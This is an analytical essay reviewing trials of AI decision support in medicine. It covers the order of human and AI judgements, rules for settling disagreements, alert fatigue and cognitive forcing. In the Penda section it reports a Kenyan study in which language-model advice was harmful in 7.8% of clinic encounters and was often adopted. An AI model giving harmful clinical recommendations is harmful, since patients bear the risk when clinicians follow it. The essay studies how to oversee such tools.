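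The most recent trial that used a language model is also the hardest to classify. Everett and colleagues enrolled 70 American doctors between December 2024 and January 2025 and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored their answers on a 19-point scale. The 27 doctors who consulted the customised GPT-4 first averaged 85%, and the 43 who consulted it second averaged 82%. The gap was 3.0 points after adjustment for differences between cases and doctors (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one that would still be worthwhile.

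Four of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these decisions, measured on a percentage scale (interval 1.1 to 16). The groups scored almost the same on the rest of the answer, where doctors listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The AI-first group's advantage deserves attention because the diagnosis and next steps matter most to a patient, but it rests on a small part of the score and a p-value of 0.026.

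The two groups also didn't get the same advice, because the model was given the AI-second doctors' answers and tended to repeat them. Its advice was therefore less likely to contradict those doctors, which could explain their lower score even if they didn't anchor on their own answers. A trial that withheld their answers from the model until it had finished its own analysis might well have found a smaller gap.

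The comparison with unaided work also has a weakness. Both AI groups beat a baseline of 75%, but no group worked without AI throughout, so the baseline is the AI-second group's own first answers. That group's improvement from 75% to 82% therefore includes whatever the doctors would have gained from thinking again without AI. The AI-first figure comes from different doctors, who never answered without AI. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors, and if stronger doctors happened to land in the AI-first sessions, there would be no way to tell from the data.

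### Equal accuracy and the question of deference

A person in a human-first workflow answers twice, and the second look at the case might help her whatever the AI contributes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, designed their experiments to avoid this common flaw by having everyone answer twice. The human-first groups answered alone and then with the AI, while the AI-first groups answered with the AI and then reconsidered with its output hidden.

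In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right on 10 of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in 12 photographs of various skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Image classifiers made the predictions, and some participants also saw explanations written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

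The order made no detectable difference to the final answers. Among the public, the AI-first and human-first groups differed by half a percentage point (p = 0.65), and the 95% interval excluded any difference much above 2.5 points. Among the physicians, the difference was 2 points (p = 0.57), but the interval ran from about −9 to 5 points, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

The abstract gives a different impression, reporting that showing the AI first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups". The discussion calls the findings clear evidence for a human-first workflow. The main support for this is a count of "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did. Among members of the public, their share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest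 increase was 19 points, for those who also saw explanations from the language model.

That count is a poor measure of deference for the physicians, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. If a physician had the same chance on each of two photographs that the AI got wrong, she would miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and count as deferential, even if she never looked at the AI's advice. The finding that physicians were "resilient" to wrong advice has the same problem, because they had very few right answers to lose.

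*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a smaller study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested how experts respond to wrong advice in each order. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories up or down by one. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when it came before their own decision and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came after. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −8 to 12 percentage points.

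The two rates measure slightly different things. In the 61 late cases, a radiologist dropped a correct first answer, which is misuse. The study's term for this is "anchoring", although the radiologist's own answer came first. The 65 early cases can include mammograms that the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. The late rate also has all 180 altered cases as its denominator. If the radiologists had been right at first in, say, 150 of them, they would have abandoned 41% of their correct first answers. On these figures, recording an answer first gave little protection.

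A heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI did seem to help. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 32 of 180 early cases and 31 of 180 late ones, about half as often as without them. But all six used heatmaps in their last session, after they had already worked with an AI that was often wrong. The statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts: a 44% reduction in the odds of following early wrong advice, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, compared with 17.8% in the counts.

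AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers recommend doing a first reading without AI and recording it. There are good reasons for both, such as keeping disagreements visible, but this experiment doesn't show that they reduce mistakes when the AI is wrong.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Participants | AI | Measure | Human-first | AI-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
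| Barinov and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Ultrasound software, 2018 | Average AUC | 0.78 | **0.82** | 0.86 |
| Green and Chen | Lay people | Risk algorithm, 2019 | Accuracy of forecasts | **Slightly better** | Slightly worse | – |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Neural networks, 2022 | Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | Physicians | Diagnostic AI, probably 2022 or earlier | Accuracy and calibration | **Best** | Second | – |
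| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 lay people | Fictitious, right in 2 of 3 cases | Right verdict with wrong advice in view | 43.2% | 34.2% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, public | 623 lay people | Image classifier | Final accuracy | No clear difference | No clear difference | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 153 primary care physicians | Image classifier | Final accuracy | No clear difference | No clear difference | 79% |
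| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | Customised GPT-4 | Overall score | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Pesapane's study | 6 breast radiologists | Mammography AI with 30% of outputs altered | Wrong advice followed | 33.9% | 36.1% | – |

Bold marks the order that the researchers reported as better. In rows without bold, they found either no difference on the measure shown or one small enough to be due to chance.

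Answering before seeing the AI's output took little extra time where researchers measured it. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. Everett's doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI came first and 688 when it came second. After the researchers removed six AI-second doctors who had not followed the instructions, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than AI-first. Time is therefore a weak argument against recording a first answer on cases like these, though a minute and a half would matter in a clinic that allows ten minutes per patient.

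### What switching does to accuracy

The conflicting results make more sense once accuracy is separated into its parts. Take a professional who is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases on her own, and an AI that is right in 90%, with unlinked errors. The AI can correct her when she is wrong and it is right, which happens in 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of cases. It can mislead her when she is right and it is wrong, which happens in 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of cases. If she never changes an answer that the AI supports, then

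final accuracy = 0.80 + 0.18*r* − 0.08*m*

where *r* is the share of the 18% in which she switches to the AI's right answer, and *m* is the share of the 8% in which she switches to its wrong one (misuse).

| How she responds to disagreement | *r* | *m* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Switches 28% of the time, whether or not the AI is right | 0.28 | 0.28 | 82.8% |
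| Always switches | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Usually takes good advice and usually rejects bad advice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 91% |
| Always knows who is right | 1 | 0 | 98% |

The professionals in Cabitza's six medical studies changed their answer after 28% of disagreements with the AI. Someone who switched at that rate without telling good advice from bad would gain less than 3 percentage points in accuracy from an AI that is 10 points more accurate than she is. The formula also explains why late advice did so little for the veterinary radiologists. At a switching rate of 5%, the same AI would raise her accuracy only from 80% to 80.5%.

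Changing the order can affect the result by changing *r*, *m* or both. If early advice makes people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, both rise together. This improves decisions only if the AI is more accurate than the professional. With these figures, each 10-percentage-point increase in both *r* and *m* adds 1.8 points and removes 0.8, a net gain of 1 point. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the weights would be 0.14 and 0.24, and the same increase would lead to a net loss of 1 point. These net effects stay the same if the AI and the professional tend to make errors on the same cases, because both weights shrink by the same amount.

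In an AI-first workflow, *r* and *m* describe how a group's final answers differ from what its members would have answered alone. The formula also fixes the professional's own accuracy at 80%, but the order may change that too. A radiologist who knows she must answer before any help arrives might look harder. If this raised her unaided accuracy from 80% to 83%, blind switching at 28% would bring her to about 85%, a bigger gain than switching alone would provide.

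### How good the AI has to be

In practice, changing the order is unlikely to raise *r* and *m* by the same amount. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's. In a human-first workflow, they accept 50% of corrections and follow 10% of wrong advice. In an AI-first workflow, they accept 60% of corrections but follow 30% of wrong advice.

| AI accuracy | Human-first | AI-first |
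|---|---|---|
| 80% | **86.4%** | 84.8% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| 95% | 89.1% | **90.2%** |

The doctors behave the same way in every row, but an experiment with the weakest AI would favour answering first, and one with the strongest would favour early advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, researchers would need a very large sample to find any difference. Experiments can therefore produce different results about which order is better even when people respond to the order in the same way.

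The veterinary data show a similar trade-off. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the right answer is most reliable. When the software was right, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the human-first group 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Because early advice gained 2 points in the first case and lost 4 in the second, it improves overall accuracy if the software is right more than two thirds of the time. This software was right on 94% of all findings. The standard errors are almost as large as the differences, so the two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide.

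Xu's melanoma experiment shows the same arithmetic for a different design choice. When members of the public saw an explanation from the language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. With a bare prediction, it rose by 8.6 or fell by 14.6. The explanations look more dangerous, but the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, so on average they added

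(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points,

compared with 4.7 for the bare prediction. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, explanations would have cost them about 4 points and bare predictions 3. Anything that makes an AI more persuasive, including showing it early, increases both the gains from a good system and the losses from a bad one.

This is a reason to be careful with old results. The newest model in the comparisons is a version of GPT-4, which better systems have since replaced. As an AI improves, it has fewer chances to mislead a professional, so whichever order makes her follow it more does increasingly better on average. If the AI in the formula were right 99% of the time, the weights would be 0.198 for taking corrections and 0.008 for misuse, and misuse would hardly matter to a hospital concerned only with average accuracy. But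 a system can do worse at a new hospital than in the trial that justified its use. Following it early would then start to do harm, and with an AI-first workflow the hospital would have no unaided answers from which to notice the change.

Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. If an error the AI introduces does three times as much harm as one it removes, the weight on *m* in the formula rises from 0.08 to 0.24, and blind switching is no longer worthwhile even though the AI is more accurate. The two orders may also produce different kinds of error. For findings where a false alarm is dangerous, such as those that would lead to needless treatment, the veterinary radiologists raised false alarms in 7% of cases with early advice and 9% with late advice. The software seldom raised false alarms, and its advice seems to have kept some of the AI-first group from raising them.

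### Telling good advice from bad

More deference can bring a professional up to the level of the AI, but no further. To do better than the AI, she has to know something about when it is wrong. In the formula, she beats an AI that is right 90% of the time when

0.18 × (1 − *r*) < 0.08 × (1 − *m*)

The left side is the share of cases in which she refuses a correction, and the right side is the share in which she catches the AI's mistake. A professional who takes 70% of corrections and follows 20% of wrong advice refuses corrections in 5.4% of cases and catches mistakes in 6.4%, so she reaches 91%. One who takes only half of the corrections can't beat the AI even if she never follows wrong advice.

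By this standard, neither order has produced good results. The ultrasound radiologists, the veterinary radiologists, the physicians who diagnosed skin conditions and the members of the public who looked at moles all did worse on average with the AI than it did alone. Everett's doctors also scored slightly below the model in both orders, though the difference was too small to be certain. In these experiments the order mostly determined how far people moved towards the AI's accuracy, and an organisation that wanted only that accuracy could get more of it by telling people to copy the AI's answer.

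An order that improved discrimination would be more valuable, because it would both raise *r* and lower *m*, and so help whether the AI was better or worse than the professional. Only Yin and colleagues report clear evidence of such an improvement, and it came from answering first. In the veterinary experiment, answering first made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad, which looks like less deference rather than better judgement. In Pesapane's study, the radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both orders.

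One possible explanation is that Yin's physicians could compare the AI's reasons with their own. Yin and colleagues found that those who had answered first engaged more actively with its reasons. The veterinary radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag. A professional's own opinion doesn't help much in checking a bare number, because nobody can tell from the number what the software detected or missed. Heatmaps may have helped Pesapane's radiologists by giving them more to compare with their own readings. If this explanation is right, a recorded first answer is useful mainly when the AI also provides something that a professional can check. An experiment could test this by varying both the order and whether the AI gives reasons, with everyone answering twice. Xu and colleagues came close to this design and found no overall benefit from either order, but most of their participants were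 lay people, and the physicians could seldom diagnose the photographs alone.

The better order may also change from case to case. Suppose an AI is right 97% of the time when it is confident and 70% when it is not, and a doctor is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case. Copying the AI would raise her accuracy by 17 points in the first kind and lower it by 10 in the second. Early advice could then be better when the AI is confident and late advice better when it is not, and an experiment that averaged over all the cases might show no difference. In the experiment with physiatrists in *The Devil's Advocate*, the effect of late advice depended on how difficult the video was, which suggests that averages do hide such differences.

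## What should happen when the machine contradicts a formed judgement

When a radiologist has recorded "normal" and the software then flags the left breast, either the same radiologist or someone else has to resolve the disagreement. The hospital's rule for who decides affects which errors it catches and which new ones it introduces.

### Four rules for settling a disagreement

The simplest rule is to let the same professional look again and decide. A hospital can also require professionals to give a reason whenever they override the AI, ask another person to decide, or follow the more cautious answer, which in cancer screening means recalling the patient for tests.

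| Rule | Cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same professional reconsiders | A second look at each disagreement | Slips that she recognises when she looks again | Leaves errors that she would make twice |
| She must give a reason to override | A note for each override | Wrong answers that she would have kept out of habit | Adds misuse when giving way is easier than explaining |
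| Another human decides | A colleague's time | Errors peculiar to the first professional | Leaves errors that most professionals make |
| The more cautious answer wins | Tests or treatment for everyone flagged | Every miss that the AI flags | Adds every false alarm from either side |

No rule for disagreements can catch an error that the professional and the AI share.

Requiring a reason only when a radiologist keeps her answer makes keeping it harder than changing it. This should reduce disuse, because a radiologist who would have kept "normal" out of habit may find that she has no reason to write down. It should also increase misuse, because a tired radiologist with a correct answer can avoid the form by accepting the alert. Requiring a reason whether she keeps or changes her answer would remove the imbalance but add typing.

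The cautious rule can have very serious downsides, even though it sounds safe. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the mammograms of 45,602 women from two NHS screening centres in London. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI tool's, and had pairs of experienced readers arbitrate where each centre's rules required it. They followed the women for 39 months so they could also count cancers found after the screening.

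If a recall by either the first reader or the AI had been enough, the programme would have recalled 65.4% of the women with cancer and 11.8% of those without. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 3.2%. Accepting either recall would have brought back about 117 more women with cancer and about 3,860 more without, or 33 needless recalls for each additional woman with cancer. Some of those 117 recalls might not have led to a diagnosis, because the AI often marked the wrong place.

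### Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule that treats agreement and disagreement differently. The physician makes a diagnosis first. If a diagnostic AI agrees, her diagnosis stands and nobody else needs to look. If it contradicts her, another physician must give an opinion. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

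1. A colleague who gives a second opinion is a peer, and a peer's view deserves equal weight.
2. The physician in charge therefore can't dismiss that view without justification. The two settle their disagreement by exchanging reasons.
3. An AI can't take part in that exchange. Tools that show which features influenced its output only help the physician interpret it, and don't supply the AI's reasons.
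4. A physician whom an AI contradicts still carries the burden of proof, but can neither persuade the AI nor let its reasons persuade her.
5. Another physician can exchange reasons and bear responsibility, so a human should resolve the conflict.

They compare the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. In their view, the first physician shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But his death doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be right. If no third doctor were available, it would be strange to ignore it. The physician could look at the part of the image that worried her colleague and take responsibility for whatever she then concluded.

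Closing a case when the physician and the AI agree is the riskiest part of the proposal, because any error they share goes unnoticed. Two human readers also share errors, so replacing a confirming colleague with an AI reduces accuracy in this way only if the AI shares more errors with the physician than the colleague did.

The rule also gives physicians an incentive to agree with the AI. A contradiction means finding a colleague and perhaps making the patient wait, while agreement requires neither. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that a physician might let the AI go first and then fit her diagnosis to its answer. They suggest either a system that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis or an appeal to professional ethics. The reactive system seems a much better safeguard, since the appeal relies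 on busy people choosing the slower route every time.

Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reject placing a heavier burden of proof on disagreement with the AI than on agreement, and defend "the symmetry of burden of proof". Symmetry is the more defensible principle, because a patient who receives the wrong treatment has the same complaint whether or not the AI agreed with the doctor. But if doctors had to justify every agreement in full, the AI would save little work. A hospital could instead have a colleague review a random sample of agreements. This would help few patients directly, but it would show how often the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong answer.

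Kempt and Nagel's claim that an AI can't exchange reasons is dated, because they wrote before doctors could argue with a language model about a diagnosis. A current model can defend its answer and respond to objections, but this is useful only if good objections affect its answer more than bad ones do. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, they did for the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering, but there was hardly any difference for GPT-4o.

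Another problem is deciding what counts as a contradiction. This is easy for a yes-or-no reading, but many diagnoses are ranked lists or probabilities. If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 40% and an AI puts it at 60%, the treatment may be the same either way. A hospital that used the rule would have to say how far apart two opinions must be to trigger it, and that threshold would determine how many colleagues it needed. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's efficiency, and they exempt places where no doctor is available.

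### Whether another human can rescue a correct alert

The proposal assumes that a second physician is a good judge of who is right. In the running example, the radiologist and the AI disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. Suppose the second physician is also right 80% of the time overall, but repeats half of the radiologist's errors. He will side with the AI in only 9 of the 18 cases where it is right, and with the radiologist in 7 of the 8 where she is right. Adding the 72 cases in which the radiologist and the AI were both right gives 88 correct answers, fewer than the 90 from the AI alone. If his errors were independent of hers, the total would be about 93.

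Warren's arbitrators seem to have had this difficulty with the hardest cancers. The published percentages imply that the first reader or the AI recalled 124 women whose cancers were found only after the original screening, either between rounds or at the next one. Arbitration kept 31 of those recalls (25%) and about 27% of the recalls of women without cancer, so on these later cancers it did no better than keeping a quarter of the recalls at random. For cancers that the original screening had found, it kept 93% of the recalls.

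The arbitrators often had good grounds for overruling the AI. They dismissed 93 correct AI recalls. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these, and in 36 of the 84 the AI hadn't marked it, so arbitrators who checked the areas it did mark would have found nothing. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use. An arbitrator who saw no change since the last screening might reasonably have discounted the AI's recall. The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer.

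Overall, the version with the AI was no worse than two human readers, and it halved the number of initial readings. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

Arbitration removed most of the benefit of the AI's ability to find cancers early, though. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of the software, and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. When people made the arbitration decisions in Warren's study, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simulations that assume arbitrators will accept correct alerts may greatly overestimate the gain in a real screening programme.

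### Screening alerts in Germany and Hungary

The safety net in PRAIM, the German screening study, combined two of the rules. The radiologist reconsidered her reading after an alert, and if she accepted the alert, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the patient.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes Hungarian screening sites that used an AI later in the process. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. If the human readers decided against a recall but the AI flagged the case, an additional radiologist reviewed it with the AI's marks in view. Four sites tried this in 2021 and adopted it in July 2022.

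| | Germany, 2021–23 | Hungary, pilot in 2021 | Hungary, live use in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Negative readings the AI contradicted | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Alerts accepted by the reviewer | 1,077 (48%) | 22 (2%) | 48 (4%) |
| Women recalled | 541 | 22 | 48 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 13 | 11 |
| Alerts per cancer found | 11 | 79 | 108 |

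German radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, while the Hungarian reviewers accepted very few. The German software used a much stricter threshold. Its alerts also contradicted one radiologist's judgement, whereas the Hungarian alerts contradicted a decision two radiologists had already made, so fewer missed cancers were left to find.

For the same reason, the Hungarian cancers are firmer evidence of benefit. In live use, the extra review found cancers in 11 women, all of whom double reading had cleared. In the German study, each woman had two readers, and the other reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues therefore probably go too far when they write that these cancers would have gone undetected without the safety net. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was one per 1,000 higher with AI, though the radiologists chose which examinations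 to read with it.

The alerts also led to recalls that found no cancer, 337 in Germany and 37 in Hungarian live use. Germany's total recall rate still stayed about the same, perhaps because the "normal" tags discouraged other recalls. As in Germany, nobody yet knew how many of the rejected Hungarian alerts had been right, because the follow-up lasted only two to nine months.

The German study also shows how people can avoid being contradicted. Some radiologists preferred to read examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and all other examinations in their usual viewer, which gave no alerts. Their reasons may have been partly practical, because the AI viewer lacked synchronised zoom for some of the study. But if radiologists can choose a viewer without alerts, the alerts may be missing from the cases that most need them.

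### Contradicting a clinician during the visit

Radiologists can hold a mammogram for a conference, but a clinician with a patient in the room has to act within minutes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a safety net for this setting, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever she moved on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. A red alert opened a window that she had to acknowledge before continuing, but she didn't have to change her decision.

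Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back, so Penda instead ran the check as soon as the clinician finished each field. A contradiction has to come after the professional has formed a view, but it is easier to accept if she has not yet told anyone else.

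Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The first check of at least one part of the visit was red in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end. The software showed these alerts to one group of clinicians and only logged them for the other. To see how often clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda counted visits in which an alert was still red at the last check. This "left in red" rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction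 in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

Publishing each clinician's rate also changes the adjudication rule, because she can still override an alert but every override now counts against her. The physicians who rated the visits found diagnostic errors in 46% of those left in red for diagnosis and no clinically meaningful error in the rest, so a clinic that pushed the rate towards zero would probably add misuse.

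The raters judged only the written record, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where better documentation would help most. Among patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they didn't feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

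Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but such reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a prospective study of language-model advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics that looked for harmful recommendations directly. The study found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found no injured patients, but clinicians still followed bad advice at a substantial rate.

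Peer review provides a test outside medicine. At ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 completed reviews for feedback from language models. The feedback pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore it, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. The revised reviews grew by about 80 words on average, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. The feedback challenged how reviewers had supported their judgements rather than the judgements themselves, which probably made it easier to accept. The trial can't be used to measure rates of misuse and disuse, because there was no correct answer to compare the reviews with.

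### False alarms and alert fatigue

An alert that arrives after a competent professional has cleared a case is more likely to be false than the same alert on an unread case. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The software flags 80% of the women with cancer and 5% of those without. If it read all the images first, it would flag 48 women with cancer and 497 without, so about one flag in 11 would be right.

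Suppose a radiologist reads first and clears 9,600 women, 15 of whom have cancer. The software still flags 5% of the healthy women, which is 479 false alarms. If it also flagged 80% of the missed cancers, it would catch 12, and one flag in 41 would be right. But a cancer that the radiologist missed is probably hard for the software to detect too. If it catches only 5 of the 15, one flag in 97 is right.

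Someone who sees 96 false alarms for every correct one will soon start to dismiss alerts quickly. This is alert fatigue, and it can make a less sensitive alarm the better choice. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 4 of the missed cancers but cuts the false alarms to 48, so that one alert in 13 is right. If the radiologist then accepts 80% of the correct alerts, she finds 3.2 cancers on average. If she accepts only 40% of the 5 correct alerts under the looser threshold, she finds 2.

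Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold during live use in Hungary would have cut the flags from 1,186 to 457 and still included 10 of the 11 cancers. Reviewers would have read 46 flagged cases for each cancer found instead of 108. This assumes they would have made the same decisions with the shorter list, although they might have looked more carefully at each case.

At Penda, early versions of the tool gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Acting on all of them would have required clinicians to take notes very differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts and kept red alerts for gaps such as missing vital signs. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could trigger a new check of unfinished notes and produce another alert.

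But fatigue doesn't explain every ignored alert. Penda reviewed the red alerts that clinicians had left unresolved in the first month and found them generally sound. Some clinicians had written their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and the software was often too slow. A hospital with a high override rate should check for such causes before it raises the threshold.

### What no alert means

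A professional who knows that a safety net is running also learns something when it doesn't alert her. In the example with the stricter threshold, 15 of the 9,600 women the radiologist cleared have cancer, or one in 640. The software flags 52 of these women, which leaves 11 cancers among the other 9,548, or one in 868. The absence of an alert is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the software misses most of the cancers that the radiologist misses.

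If she treats it as approval, the software's check can lose its value. Suppose she reads a little faster because she expects the software to catch her mistakes, and misses 20 cancers instead of 15. If the software still flags the same share of the cancers she misses, nearly 15 will go undetected, about as many as when she read carefully without it.

AI Consult's first design showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished. But a tick looks even more like approval than a blank screen does, yet Korom and colleagues report that where the last check was green, physicians still found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits and treatment errors in 33.6%. Wording such as "check complete" might show that the software is working without suggesting that the clinician's decision is right.

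The "normal" tag in the German study was explicit approval, and radiologists read the tagged examinations faster, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations that had neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged images may also have been easier to read, so the tag didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. The radiologists still found 20 cancers in the tagged examinations, so they hadn't stopped looking. Eisemann's team suggests that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias, but the same bias could make a radiologist overlook a cancer.

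### Whether the adjudicator should know which opinion is the machine's

An adjudicator who knows which opinion came from the AI may trust it too much, or side with a colleague out of loyalty. Hiding the source prevents both, but it also removes information that helps the adjudicator weigh the opinions. An adjudicator who knows that the software doesn't use earlier mammograms can discount its alert about a spot that hasn't changed in six years, and one who knows its record on a particular scanner can give its opinion more or less weight.

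Warren and colleagues couldn't hide from the arbitrators which assessment came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the images and the human reader's decision was on paper. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. Their dissatisfaction could reflect distrust of the machine or the poor marks it had often made on those images. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same marks to different arbitrators and attributing them to a colleague in half the cases.

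Removing the label doesn't always hide the source. In the Hungarian workflow, the additional reviewer received only cases that two radiologists had cleared and the AI had flagged, so the reviewer could tell that the flag came from the AI. Mixing these cases with ordinary disagreements between radiologists would make the source harder to guess, if both kinds of case were marked in the same format.

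An adjudicator can also get the benefits of both arrangements by working in two steps. She first examines the case without knowing which answer came from the software, and records her view. She then learns the source of each answer and may change her mind, but only for a reason that concerns the source, such as a known weakness of the software. This takes longer than a single look, so it is better suited to decisions that are rare or hard to reverse than to those made in a clinic with a thousand visits a day.

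## Ways to protect the first judgement

A hospital that wants to benefit from a doctor's own judgement can hide the AI's answer until she has formed her own, or show her the answer and try to make her more critical of it. The second approach is easier to fit into a working day, but it leaves no unaided judgement to compare with the AI's.

| Measure | How it works | Bias it mainly targets | Main cost |
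|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and locked initial judgement | The software shows its output only after the professional has saved an answer, and it keeps that answer | Anchoring on the AI | An extra entry for each case, and perhaps more self-anchoring |
| Delay | The output appears after a fixed wait | Anchoring on the AI | Waiting, even in easy cases |
| Advice on request | The output appears only if the professional asks for it | Anchoring on the AI, and resistance to unwanted advice | She may not ask when she is confident and wrong |
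| Evidence without a verdict | The software shows measurements or similar cases but gives no answer | Anchoring on the AI's answer | More work for the professional |
| Stated uncertainty | The software shows how likely its answer is to be right | Automation bias | False reassurance if the figure is unreliable |
| Explanations | The software gives reasons or marks the relevant area | Automation bias and disuse | Reading time, and persuasive arguments for wrong answers |
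| Warnings and training | The professional learns how and when the AI fails | Automation bias | Time away from patients, and perhaps distrust of good advice |

### Recording, waiting and asking

The first three measures are examples of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Clinicians used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before they had AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early test of cognitive forcing with AI.

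In one study, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of cases. Three "forcing" designs delayed the AI's advice. In the first, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the advice. Two simpler designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Each person worked with two designs.

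This table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half the accuracy people lost by seeing its advice. But people also seem to have followed good advice less often, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If people always responded this way, forcing would reduce average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. Changing the order of advice can produce the same trade-off between misuse and disuse.

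The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded answer to a delay, at least for accuracy.

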